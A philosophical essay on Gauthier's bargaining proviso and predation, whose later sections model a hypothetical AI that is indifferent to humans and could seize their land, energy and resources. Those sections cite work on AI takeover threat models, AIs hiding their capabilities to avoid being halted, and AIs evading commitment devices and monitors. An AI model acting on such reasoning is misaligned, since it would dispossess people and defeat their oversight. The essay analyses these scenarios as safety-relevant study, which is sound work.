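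The proviso binds McDonald only towards people with whom he expects to gain by cooperating, so if McDougal has nothing to offer except permission, McDonald can ignore him and keep 12. The problem returns if they could do something useful together. Suppose a shared mill would add 10. If the bargain started from what they have when both farm freely, McDonald would end with 17 and McDougal with 8. But the proviso makes it start from what they have when McDonald holds back, so they end with 13 and 12. McDonald prefers 13 to the 12 he would keep by ignoring McDougal, but he still loses 4 because he was the better farmer.

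One might accept this result and say that he should pay. The economist Robert Frank argues in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that the worse-off give the better-off people to feel superior to, and that the better-off owe them something for this service, which the market does not price. In reply to Frank, Hubin and Lambeth imagine two castaways on separate, equally well-supplied islands, one energetic and one lazy. Gauthier says that if people live apart and each provides for himself, the outcome cannot be unjust. But if both castaways care about being ahead, the energetic one violates the proviso by working hard, even if neither knows that the other exists, because preferences count whether or not anyone learns that they have been met. Hubin and Lambeth find it implausible that the energetic castaway owes the lazy one anything.

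### Whether the parties may care about winning

Gauthier's defenders can reply that the proviso isn't meant for people like the farmers. He intends it to apply "under the assumptions of individual utility maximization and mutual unconcern". Mutual unconcern, which he also calls non-tuism, means that people take no interest in one another's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumes this because he wants to show that morality is rational even for people who don't care about others. Narveson gave a reply along these lines in *McDonald and McDougal, Pride and Gain, and Justice* (1988).

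Hubin answers that wanting to outdo someone is different from caring how satisfied he is. McDonald wants the bigger harvest, and he would have it even if McDougal didn't mind losing. So mutual unconcern in Gauthier's sense allows the farmers' rivalry, but it excludes Ellen's spite, because she enjoys frustrating Todd's preference. To exclude the rivalry as well, Gauthier would need the stronger assumption that people don't care how they compare with others.

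Hubin takes Narveson to defend this stronger assumption by arguing that people who want to outdo each other have nothing to gain from a bargain. But such people can sometimes gain. They may compete over different things, or may both want the higher income and the better degree but care about them to different extents, so that each can give way on what matters less to him. The two farmers could gain from a mill despite their rivalry. Hubin adds that if people were in strict competition, a contractarian should conclude that no moral rules apply between them, rather than apply the rules that would suit them if they wanted something else.

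Hubin and Lambeth also argue that even people who care only about their own gain have reason to care about their relative position, because someone with more wealth or strength than the people he deals with is more likely to get what he wants from them. If real people do care about their relative position, it is hard to see why they should keep a bargain that only people indifferent to it would have made. McDonald can raise this objection just as well as the master could object that he had never been in the position from which the bargain was supposed to start.

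Hubin reports that Gauthier, in his 1988 reply to his critics, provisionally suggested a smaller role for non-tuism but hoped a less radical change would be enough.

Dimock (1999), in *Defending Non-Tuism*, defends the assumption in a different way. She argues that people would do better if they kept their concern for others out of the bargain, not that they would do better without that concern. Suppose Carol takes pleasure in whatever Ben gains. Ann might then demand a larger share to match the extra satisfaction Carol gets from Ben's share. Dimock says Ben and Carol have no reason to recognise this claim, because they would do better to leave Ann out.

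This is the kind of self-interested reason Gauthier needs for ignoring some preferences, but it does not easily apply to the farmers. If they build the mill and ignore their rivalry, McDonald ends with 17 and McDougal with 8. If they count the rivalry, McDonald ends with 13 and McDougal with 12, so only McDonald gains by leaving it out. He could threaten to build the mill with somebody else, but then his terms would depend on whether he could find another partner.

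### Theory and intuition

Gauthier's more general reply to all these cases is that he trusts "theory rather than intuition". In *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, he likewise indicates that he is not concerned with reconciling his theory with our moral intuitions. He could say that if the theory permits what Manny does, our discomfort is not evidence against the theory.

Hubin and Lambeth reply that their examples not only offend conventional morality but also cast doubt on whether rational people would bind themselves to the proviso, a doubt Gauthier has to answer by his own standards. The reply is stronger for McDonald than for Manny's children. The children want to serve Manny, so they have no complaint that counts in Gauthier's theory, and the objection must come from an outsider's moral judgement. McDonald does have a complaint, because he would have to give up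 some of what he can produce by himself and can ask what he gets in return.

A proportionality clause would not resolve the case of the two farmers, because one's gain equals the other's loss. A better counterfactual would not help either, since no crueller neighbour distorts the comparison and the length of the absence we imagine makes no difference. Hubin and Lambeth think the principle itself is at fault, because people sometimes have a right to benefit themselves at another's expense. We could add an exception for fair competition to the proviso, but we would then need to know which kinds of competition are fair, and the proviso was meant to determine that.

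Hubin and Lambeth consider it a major attraction of Gauthier's theory that the bargain starts from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, rather than from whatever people can seize. They reject only his attempt to derive those rights from the proviso, but they do not offer another derivation. A contractarian who agrees with them has to find one that does not assume the rights, or the master and the fighter will ask why they should respect those rights.

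## A strong party with little to gain from the weak one: where the proviso stops applying

The master in the slave parable wants the slave alive and working. The proviso is harder to defend when the strong party has little use for the weak one. Suppose two men, Big and Little, can each make one good day for himself or give two good days to the other. If they help each other, each gets two good days instead of one. But Big is strong enough to burn Little alive, he would get three good days from doing so, and he does not care what happens to Little.

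Burning Little is predation by the absence test, since each man would have one good day if the other did not exist. From that baseline, the surplus is two days, and splitting it equally would leave each man with two days in total. Big gets three by burning Little, so he does that instead. Little can't offer him anything better. Even if Little gave him two days and asked for nothing back, Big would still have only three, including the one he makes for himself.

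The less Little can offer, the smaller the gain for which Big will kill him, however much Little suffers. If Little can give only 1.1 days, a straight exchange leaves Big with 1.1, so he will burn Little for 1.2. If Little has nothing to give, Big will burn him for anything more than the one day he makes on his own.

The figure of 1.2 assumes that the men can only make a straight exchange, which favours Little, who gets two days for 1.1. If they could draw lots so that Big sometimes kept his own day while Little still helped him, Gauthier's minimax relative concession would give Big about 1.3 days. Big would then spare Little if burning him brought 1.2 days, but not if it brought 1.4. So Big has to compare what he gains by predation with his share of the bargain, which may be more than a straight exchange would give him.

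### The compliance condition

A self-interested strong party will keep the proviso only if its share of a predation-free bargain is at least what predation would bring it, net of costs. If the two parties split the surplus equally, this means

d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 ≥ v − c,

where d1 and d2 are the predation-free baselines of the strong and the weak party, S is what they can produce together, v is what the strong party would have after predation, and c is what predation costs it. The costs include guards, retaliation and lost trade with anyone who refuses to deal with predators.

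| Strong party | Share of a predation-free bargain | Net result of predation | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver | 50 | 36 | Yes |
| Better fighter | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Master | 6 | 7 | No |
| Big | 2 | 3 | No |

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The weaver and the fighter would rather accept a clean bargain than prey on their partners, but they would do better still if the bargain started from what they could take. Their partners can at least hope to hold out for clean terms, whereas Big and the master would reject those terms even if no others were on offer.

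Under the formula, the weak party is safe only if predation would improve the strong party's position by no more than half the surplus. If the strong party becomes more self-sufficient, it needs the weak one less, which shrinks the surplus. If it becomes better armed, it loses less by preying on the weak one. Either change can leave the weak party unsafe, even if it is as productive as before.

Little's chances improve if he can help Big again and again. Suppose they face the same choice every week. Big can have two days each week if he spares Little, or three this week and one in every later week if he burns him. Burning therefore gains him one day now and loses him one day in each week that follows. If he values each week at a fraction δ of the week before, he spares Little when

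δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

or when δ is at least one half. But patience protects Little only from predation that destroys him. If Big could force him to work and get 2.5 good days every week, he would prefer that to the two days he gets by cooperating, however much he cared about the future.

A predator who hides his conduct well enough loses no trade by it. A powerful friend of Little's might threaten Big, but Gauthier wants his argument to work even among people who take no interest in one another. Such people would protect Little only if he were useful to them, and if he has little to offer Big, he may have little to offer them either.

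### People with whom there is nothing to gain

Gauthier does not claim that the proviso binds everyone towards everyone. On page 193 of *Morals by Agreement*, quoted in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, he says that rational people accept it in so far as they expect to benefit from dealing with others. "Without the prospect of agreement and society, there would be no morality," he writes, and the proviso would have no rationale. On page 201, as Lehning quotes him, he first requires that people acquire their endowments without taking advantage of any other person, then narrows this to "more precisely, of any other co-operator".

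It isn't obvious whether this restriction releases Big from the proviso. Cooperating with Little would leave him better off than being alone, because he would have two days instead of one, but no better off than burning Little would. If the right comparison is with being alone, as in Gauthier's absence test, Big is a prospective cooperator and the proviso forbids the burning. If it is with the best he can do by any means, the proviso does not apply to him. When Little has nothing to offer, Big has no prospect of gaining from cooperation on either comparison.

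Mack asks about two people who have nothing to trade but could hurt each other. Page 193 of Gauthier's book suggests that nothing forbids either from attacking. Elsewhere, Gauthier counts an agreement to avoid "mutually destructive conflict" as cooperation, so the two would have a reason to leave each other alone. But Mack points out that the ban on aggression would then come from an agreement, whereas Gauthier says people must accept the proviso before they can agree. A peace agreement also wouldn't protect Little, who cannot hurt Big.

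Other forms of contractarianism have the same limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party to the contract must be able to contribute something or at least threaten to destabilize the arrangement, because everyone has to benefit from including everyone else. This could leave severely disabled people, the global poor and animals without any claim to justice, which critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find unacceptable. Scanlon can reply that his contract covers only one part of morality, so cruelty to an animal may be wrong for another reason. Gauthier can't easily give this reply, because he wants to derive moral constraints from each agent's pursuit of his own aims, and Big's aims do not include Little's welfare.

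### Acquiescing to bad terms

Sometimes the weak party has something to offer, but not enough to attract the strong party to a bargain from a predation-free baseline. If she insists on that baseline, the strong party has no reason to deal with her, and she ends up worse off than if she had given in. Gauthier advises her to acquiesce (p. 230), as the slave does while her master can still recapture her.

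Suppose burning Little would bring Big 2.5 days. A clean bargain offers Big only two, so he would turn it down. Little can save himself by helping Big every time and accepting help in return only two times in five, chosen by lot. Big can then expect 2.6 days and Little 0.8. Little survives, but he is worse off than if Big had never existed.

Because Little is only acquiescing, he will stop helping on these terms if Big loses the power to burn him. Big therefore has to keep that power, whatever that takes, for as long as he wants the help.

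Gauthier uses this sort of fragility as an argument for the proviso. He claims that cooperation without it tends to be unstable and to depend on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology. An ideology might persuade slaves that they owe their masters service, but only until they see through it. People may put up with an arrangement because they inherited it, and stop once they begin to question it. Superior technology, however, doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. Little can understand why he is helping Big and still have no better option. Such an arrangement may last as long as the difference in technology does, which could be a very long time if the strong party uses its gains to stay ahead.

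### What Gauthier concedes about technology

Gauthier admits on page 231 that people with superior technology will often be able to violate the proviso and then induce others to acquiesce. He explains that technology makes people better able to achieve their ends, so having more of it is in a sense a form of superior rationality. The argument for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational, and on this view parties with unequal technology are not.

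With this concession, Gauthier again faces the case of the Purple People, who could destroy the Greens without serious risk. Narrow compliance, which he had not yet proposed in 1979, gives the Purples a reason for restraint only if they would lose more in trade than they would gain by taking what the Greens have. Otherwise, the Hobbists could accept Gauthier's account of narrow compliance and still recommend the attack.

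His explanation is also puzzling. Gauthier's assumption that bargainers are equally rational means roughly that no one expects others to make a concession that he would refuse in their place. People with spears can reason about a bargain as well as people with guns. Guns change what happens if a bargain is refused, which is a difference in power, not in reasoning. If any greater ability to achieve one's ends counts as superior rationality, physical strength should count too. The weaver could then say that her talent for raiding makes her more rational than the potter, and that the argument for the proviso therefore does not cover her.

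Gauthier might answer that individuals are usually close enough in strength for the argument to work, while whole peoples with different weapons may not be. That seems a reasonable reply, but it makes the limit a matter of degree, which depends on how much the strong party could gain by predation and how much it would lose. The compliance condition already measures these gains and losses without any mention of rationality.

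Gauthier discusses an encounter between unequal technologies on page 296 of the book, in a passage that *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* also quotes. He writes that the customs of the native North Americans had been effective adaptations to an environment they could not transform, and that European technology made those customs obsolete, turning practices once needed for survival into "a form of play". He is describing what happens to a way of life when a more powerful one arrives, not conquest or forced labour.

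The proviso might permit a good deal of harm in such an encounter. The absence test, which lets Gauthier's self-sufficient Columbus crowd the inhabitants, would also let newcomers who need nothing from the inhabitants take over much of their common hunting land. The newcomers would have had that land anyway if the continent had been empty, so taking it does not better their situation through the inhabitants' presence. They would violate the proviso if they forced people to work or lived off crops others had grown. A strong party with no use for the weak has less reason to exploit them, but it can still ruin them by taking the resources they live on, which the absence test does not count as predation.

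### Whether the baseline is still fair

Gauthier's concession leaves it unclear whether Big does anything wrong. On what we can call the motive reading, a predation-free baseline is still the fair one, and superior strength only removes Big's reason to respect it. On the scope reading, the claim that this baseline is fair no longer holds either. The proviso then applies only between people who are roughly equal and need each other, so it doesn't apply between Big and Little.

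The motive reading fits Gauthier's description of these cases. He says technologically superior people violate the proviso, which they could not do if it did not apply to them. His advice to acquiesce also seems to assume a standard of fairness that the terms fail to meet. A defender of the scope reading could reply that acquiescing just means yielding to force.

Gauthier's argument from the ideal actor also supports the motive reading. The ideal actor does not know whether she is Big or Little, so she lacks the reason to reject the proviso that real differences in technology give Big. In the passage Lehning quotes from pages 258 and 259, she must forbid taking advantage, "supposing the possibility of mutual benefit". Big and Little could both benefit from helping each other, so she would forbid the burning.

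But this reading creates a problem for Gauthier. Lehning says that Gauthier's project succeeds only if the ideal actor's choice coheres with what rational individuals would choose for themselves, and in the case of Big and Little the two choices differ. Gauthier can condemn the burning, but he can't show Big that it is irrational, which was the point of deriving morality from rational choice. As in 1979, he can't offer the strong a self-interested reason for restraint.

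The scope reading avoids this conflict by dropping the condemnation. It fits the restriction to cooperators on page 201, Gauthier's statement on page 232 that "morals arise in and from the rational agreement of equals", and his description of impartial morality as dependent on equal rationality. If that equality is missing, there may be no impartial morality for Big to violate. Little would then have no complaint under Gauthier's theory, and a strong party could free itself from the proviso by becoming stronger. Anyone who values the proviso because it protects people from predation would have to accept that the protection ends when predation becomes most tempting.

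Neither reading fits every passage, but we can partly reconcile them by looking at what the weak party can offer. If Little can give Big two days, both men could benefit from cooperating, and the argument from the ideal actor applies even though Big would gain more by burning him. The motive reading seems better here. If Little has nothing to give, they cannot both benefit, so the argument does not apply and Gauthier has no basis for calling the burning unfair. It is odd that morality protects Little only if he can do Big some small service, but this follows from the restriction Gauthier chose.

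The choice of reading could also affect how other people treat Big. On the motive reading, he is a predator, and neighbours who will deal only with people who keep the proviso have grounds to refuse to trade with him. On the scope reading, he has broken no rule, and they can keep trading with him and remain narrowly compliant. Even on the motive reading, neighbours useful to Big would lose by refusing, and they have little to fear from him unless they expect to become as dispensable as Little.

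## An AI able to take what humans own before any bargain

A hypothetical AI has its own aims, does not care what happens to people, and could seize much of what they own. Alone, the AI would make 50 units of something it values and humans would make 100, but together they would make 170. If the baseline excludes predation, the surplus from cooperating is 20, and splitting it equally gives the AI 60 and humans 110.

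Suppose the AI could instead seize resources worth 90 to it, losing 10 in the process. It would then have 50 + 90 − 10 = 130. Cooperating adds 10 to what it has alone, while seizing adds 80. The AI is in Big's position, and it misses the compliance condition by 70.

### Which numbers would have to change

If we change one number at a time, the AI stops gaining by predation at these points:

| | In the example | Where the AI becomes indifferent |
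|---|---|---|
| Cost of seizing | 10 | 80 |
| Value to the AI of what it can seize | 90 | 20 |
| What the AI and humans make together | 170 | 310 |

Smaller changes would be enough in combination. If seizing used up 40 and brought in 70, and the joint product were 210, the AI would have 80 either way.

Even if humans gave the AI all 20 units of the surplus, it would have only 70, less than the 130 it could get by force. To match the 130, humans would have to keep only 40 of the 170, which is 60 less than they would have had if there were no AI. They might still agree to this, but they would only be acquiescing.

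The AI can also seize resources first and bargain afterwards. Suppose it spends 10 units to take 90 from humans without damaging anything, leaving them with 10. If the two sides then work together, they have 160 to divide. The surplus is again 20, so the AI ends with 140 and humans with 20. If the AI only threatens the seizure, it keeps the 10 it would have spent, and the same rule gives it 145 and humans 25. Humans gain by accepting either agreement, but even 25 is less than a quarter of the 110 they would have if the AI bargained without seizing or threatening to seize anything.

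### What the AI would have without humans

The proviso seems to forbid the seizure, since the AI ends up with more than 50 and humans with less than 100, but the AI's baseline of 50 needs to be justified. Under Gauthier's test, the baseline is how the AI would have fared in the absence of humans. Since humans built it, it would have nothing if they had never existed. Its baseline would be 0, the surplus would be 70, and a clean bargain would give it only 35. Humans could also do almost anything to it without violating the proviso, for the same reason that an abusive father passes the test.

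We can avoid this by asking what the AI would produce if it existed and humans did not. But much of what humans own is land, energy and ore, which the AI would have all to itself if there were no humans. Suppose the whole 90 consists of such things. Alone, the AI would then have 140. After the seizure it has 130, so by the absence test it has not bettered its situation, and the proviso permits the seizure. There is also nothing left to bargain over, since 140 and 100 add up to more than the 170 they can make together. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, measures the AI's baseline in roughly this way, giving it all the resources in his model and no human contribution. He sets aside where the AI came from.

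If we credit the AI with only 50, we assume that humans already have a right to the rest. Gauthier's argument about Eve's farm was meant to establish such rights, but it was the weakest part of his derivation. The proviso therefore protects human labour and the things people have made better than it protects the land they live on. A self-sufficient AI that covered their fields with solar panels would be in the same position as Columbus.

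Even where the proviso clearly applies, the AI needs a reason to obey it, and Gauthier concedes that superior technology can remove that reason. Two recent papers discuss other possible restraints on the AI.

### Reasons to take less than everything

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. He starts with a case in which humans can still punish theft. The AI then trades if punishing theft would leave humans better off than tolerating it. If punishing theft would leave them worse off, the AI knows they won't do it, so it steals.

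Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals. Each AI controls its own territory, and humans can move part of their production from one to another. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and it has less to take later. It may do better to skim, which means taking little enough that they stay.

In the next case, humans have nowhere to go. The AI still has a stake in what they will produce, which the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest when he wrote about autocrats. People who expect to lose everything stop producing, so a patient AI taxes them instead. Suppose that stealing everything adds 80 to the AI's position this year but only 20 in each later year, and that a tax adds 50 every year. If the AI values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, it taxes when

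50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

or when δ is at least one half. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term aims. An AI like that might be less inclined to seek power, but if it had power anyway, it would take everything at once.

Thompson's AI never trades in either of these cases. A clean bargain adds 10 a year and a tax adds 50, so the AI always prefers the tax, for which humans get nothing in return. The tax violates the proviso every year, and the AI limits it only to avoid a smaller harvest the next year. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery. A patient AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and keep them healthy if that raised what it could extract from them, as would a prudent master in Gauthier's parable.

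His last case comes closer to what Gauthier wanted. The AI meets humans only once, so it has no stake in their future. It would steal any surplus they produced, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can rob them of the little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Suppose the zinc will be worth 10 to the AI when it arrives, and that the AI could gain 8 now by ignoring the humans and doing something else. It will pay for the zinc if it values a later gain at least 80% as much as the same gain now. Both sides are then better off than if they had ignored each other.

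Humans' refusal to produce is more credible than the refusal Gauthier recommended to the producer facing a fighter. That producer had to commit to turning down an offer better than her alternative. Humans need no such commitment, because they have no reason to make zinc that the AI will steal.

But this result depends on assumptions that favour humans. Thompson assumes that the AI gains less from robbing people who live at subsistence than from ignoring them. In the two previous cases, he assumes that the AI gains more from robbing people than from trading with them, even after they have cut back their production. If that were true here, the AI would never pay in advance. He also assumes that the AI, unlike the masters with their guards and whips, cannot force people to work.

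Withholding future output also does not protect anything that already exists. If humans stop mining zinc, the AI cannot steal the zinc they would have mined, but it can still take the mine.

### When the AI no longer needs human work

Mohseni asks what happens as an AI comes to need humans less. His model has one unit of resources to divide between the AI and humans. The AI's output is proportional to its share, as long as humans get enough to keep working for it. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it does not need them.

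Suppose the AI does not care about humans. If it leaves them a share x, it keeps 1 − x of its full output, and if it leaves them nothing, it gets θ. So the most it will leave them is

x = 1 − θ.

How much humans need depends on how productive the AI makes the resources they keep. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, if those resources become four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Exchange can then keep humans at that level only while θ is below three quarters, and only if a quarter is also enough to keep them working. Once θ reaches 1, the AI leaves them nothing. The AI's capability otherwise makes no difference, because greater capability multiplies its output with and without humans by the same amount.

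Humans can also keep something if they can impose losses on the AI in a conflict. Mohseni measures this loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce, and adds it to 1 − θ. Destroying 10 units would take away a fifth of the output of an AI that makes 50, but only a hundredth of the output of one that makes 1,000. In the example, the AI's loss from seizing would have to rise from 10 to 80. Mohseni expects the loss to shrink relative to what the AI can produce.

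Even while an AI needs humans, that need may not be enough to protect them. Mohseni distinguishes what each side would have if the other did not exist from what it would have if they failed to agree, the distinction that divides Gauthier from Viminitz. Bargaining guarantees humans only the second amount. If failing to agree would cost them part of what they had before, an AI with enough bargaining power can keep them working for less than they used to have. It can also make them compete with each other. If several groups can supply the same thing, each undercuts the others until it gets no more than it would without a deal. Thompson avoids this competition by treating humanity as a single seller.

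Thompson and Mohseni seem to reach opposite conclusions because they apply different standards. Thompson asks whether humans escape total predation, while Mohseni asks whether they are at least as well off as before AI. People who pay the AI 50 a year in tax may escape total predation but still be worse off than before AI.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree about whether the AI will keep needing what humans have yet to produce. Thompson thinks it will, because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at making zinc, it may have more valuable things to do, so it leaves the zinc to them. Mohseni grants that θ is below 1 in this case, but replies that what people add must also be worth more than the resources they need. He cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs. Smith allows an exception if energy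 can be turned into computing, because it might then be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, in his conclusion, where he says that it would have little reason to steal and that humans could perhaps pay it to limit any accidental harm. That is plausible for an AI that wants nothing humans have, but it does not follow for one that has no use for human work but wants the land and energy people live on. Suppose humans farm a valley and the AI takes 50 a year from them in tax. If it could make 60 a year by filling the valley with machines, it would evict them, and the more patient it was, the more it would be willing to pay upfront to do so.

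Thompson's results fit a period in which AIs are strong enough to take what they want but still rely on people, so I would not read them as a forecast for every AI that strong. Mohseni assumes that this period will end, but says he has not shown it. If new kinds of work for humans keep appearing, AIs might go on needing people.

If the AI ever stops needing humans and has nothing to fear from them, Mohseni thinks they can keep what they had only if it cares about them to some degree. He gives human welfare a weight α in the AI's aims and its own output a weight 1 − α. Let κ be what the AI makes from all the resources, h the share humans need, and b their welfare at that share. Leaving them that share costs the AI κh, so it does so willingly only if αb ≥ (1 − α)κh, which means

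α ≥ κh/(κh + b).

If h is a quarter and b is 0.63, α must be about 0.80 when κ is 10 and about 0.98 when κ is 100. These figures mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The required α rises only if additional resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with their value to humans, and an AI with limited aims might need to care much less about humans. But Gauthier's agents are unconcerned with one another, so their α is 0, and an AI with that α leaves humans nothing.

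### Property rules that leave humans out

If there are many AIs, they may need property rules among themselves, and those rules might also protect humans. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this. There may not be several AIs of similar ability, since one might get far enough ahead to control the rest, or they might merge. But if there are several, they can agree to respect one another's holdings without agreeing that humans own anything. Human law gives animals little protection beyond what people want for them, and for much of history people did not respect the property of other cultures. The supplement also describes a city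 whose laws assign most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice. We can be fairly sure those laws would not last, even if we may not know when they would fail.

Gauthier's theory does not rule out such an arrangement. The AIs would be like the two people in Koons's example who gain by bargaining as a bloc against a third. Each AI would benefit from respecting the other AIs' property but not from respecting ours.

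One might reply that an AI that robs humans shows itself to be a thief, so other AIs will refuse to deal with it. Gauthier hoped that such refusals would make narrow compliance advantageous. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the AI to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his own barn, but people who see him do this don't conclude that he would steal from a neighbour.

I think the comparison with a farmer taking a hen's eggs is a little too quick. Nobody supposes that the hen owns the eggs, and the farmer's neighbour does not expect to become a hen. An AI that robs humans because they are weak shows that its respect for property depends on the owner's strength, which gives other AIs that might fall behind a reason to worry. This reason has some force if they expect their relative strength to keep changing, but much less if they expect to remain able to defend themselves.

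A worried AI must also find it worthwhile to join a boycott. The AI in the example gets 70 more by seizing than by cooperating, so a boycott would have to reduce its gains by more than 70 to deter it. Each AI that joins loses trade, and it may be a robber itself. Ordinary narrow compliance would not oblige an AI to join. Koons's recursive version would, but only if its standard of fairness covered humans, and a standard that forbade stealing only from AIs would be just as stable.

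The supplement adds that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They would then not need to judge one another by how they treat humans. This is awkward for Gauthier, whose argument depends on people being able to tell what others are disposed to do. Better inspection would strengthen his case for honest dealing among AIs, but it would also let one AI see that another respects only the property of AIs, and accept it as a partner on those terms. Humans might be unable to tell an honest AI from one waiting for a chance to cheat them.

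Mohseni works out how severe the penalties would have to be. Suppose some AIs leave humans a quarter of the resources, while others, the predators, leave them nothing, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. Predators win out unless their expected penalty is at least a quarter of their resources. If monitors catch half of the predators, they must take at least half of what each caught predator has. If the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, they catch a smaller share of predators as predators become more common. Suppose monitors take everything from each predator they catch, and would catch half of the predators if no monitor were one. Predators then die out if they start as less than half of the population, and take over if they start as more.

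Courts and laws could impose such penalties, but somebody has to enforce the laws. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts and own property, so that they have more to gain from continued trade. Mohseni reports that they set aside the most capable AIs, which may not need anything from us. If laws still protect humans after humans have lost the power to enforce them, an AI must be enforcing them, or something inside the AI must make it obey. Either way, we again rely on what some AI is disposed to do.

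### Promises made while the two sides are equal

It would be better to reach an agreement before the AI can seize so much so easily. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AIs whose power is roughly equal to humanity's. He leaves out much stronger AIs because bargaining models don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a person who steps on an anthill.

War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is normally a peaceful division that both prefer. Suppose 100 units are at stake, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the total. Each side then expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. The limits of the bargain depend on what each side could win by force, so even a lasting peace of this kind need not respect the proviso.

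Goldstein gives several reasons why humans and AIs might fail to reach such a peace. One is that they may disagree about who would win. If humans put their own chance at 80 per cent and the AI puts its chance at 60 per cent, they expect 64 and 48 from a war. These add up to more than 100, so no division satisfies both. He thinks such mistakes are likely because test scores are a poor guide to success in war, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and people may not believe that an AI could disobey. Mohseni adds that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, an AI has reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it cares about humans.

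A second difficulty arises even if both sides judge the odds correctly, because the AI is becoming stronger. Suppose humans would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. Each year there are 100 units to divide. A war now would destroy a fifth of each year's units, and the winner would take the rest for both years. Humans can therefore expect 56 units a year from fighting now, or 112 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI could offer them all 100 units this year, but next year it would have to leave them only 8, which is what they could then expect from a war. Peace would give them at most 108 units in total, so they fight now.

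Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 80 this year and 40 next year. Humans would have 120 instead of 112, and the AI would have 80 instead of the 48 it could expect from war. But next year the AI could break its promise and take 92 instead of 60. Goldstein points out that some of the most important bargains would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, and being allowed to improve itself would make it stronger, so even a compromise would change what each side can demand next.

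Gauthier's 1994 argument about the two farmers helps here. The AI can compare the whole course of making the promise, enjoying peace and keeping its word with what it would have had without the promise. The whole course is better, by 80 to 48, and this remains true next year, so by Gauthier's test the AI should keep its word. Because the AI actually made this promise, it cannot complain that it is being held to a bargain nobody made.

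But humans would have to know that the AI reasons in this way, and Goldstein notes that people can tell little about an AI's plans by looking inside it. The promise also binds the AI only to the terms it accepted, which reflect the odds of a war. Mohseni recommends building devices that commit AIs to future terms while humans can still stop the development of more capable AIs. He admits that an AI may later become clever enough to get around such a device.

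Goldstein draws on Schelling to explain why simple limits are easier to keep to than complicated ones. Enemies often restrain themselves at a line both can recognise, such as a coast or a ban on a type of weapon, which Schelling called a focal point. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs will lack focal points, because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory that correspond to ours. "Each side keeps what it had before" might look like a natural line to us, but an AI that began with nothing, on hardware owned by a company, has less reason to see it that way. Goldstein suggests giving AIs some territory of their own, partly so that both sides would have a line to respect.

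### Reasoning about the theory and obeying it

Gauthier wanted to show that agents with any aims at all have reason to accept something close to ordinary liberal morality. A philosopher with that goal also risks favouring a premise because it leads to the conclusion he wants, and people who study bargaining for other purposes have had little use for the proviso. If the argument fails as a justification, that morality lacks the foundation Gauthier wanted. But if we use the argument to forecast what an AI will do, we might give power to a system because we believe it will deal fairly once it is intelligent enough. Binmore's separation of predicting from justifying matters more here than it did for the hot-dog vendors, because a forecast has to start from what the AI could actually take.

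Language models can already reason in Gauthier's terms to some extent. *MoReBench* (2025) includes 30 dilemmas that a model must reason through using his theory, and another model scores the reasoning against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. Models averaged 56.7 out of 100, with individual models ranging from 27.3 to 72.2, compared with averages of 65.9 for Kantian and 64.8 for utilitarian reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) let three models choose their own approach to moral questions and found that the models consistently used Gauthier's theory least of the five tracked.

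Neither result shows that a model is bound by the proviso, and even a perfect score would not. The Hobbists among the Purple People could have explained why Gauthier thought they should trade with the Greens. An AI could correctly give the same explanation and still take the 130.
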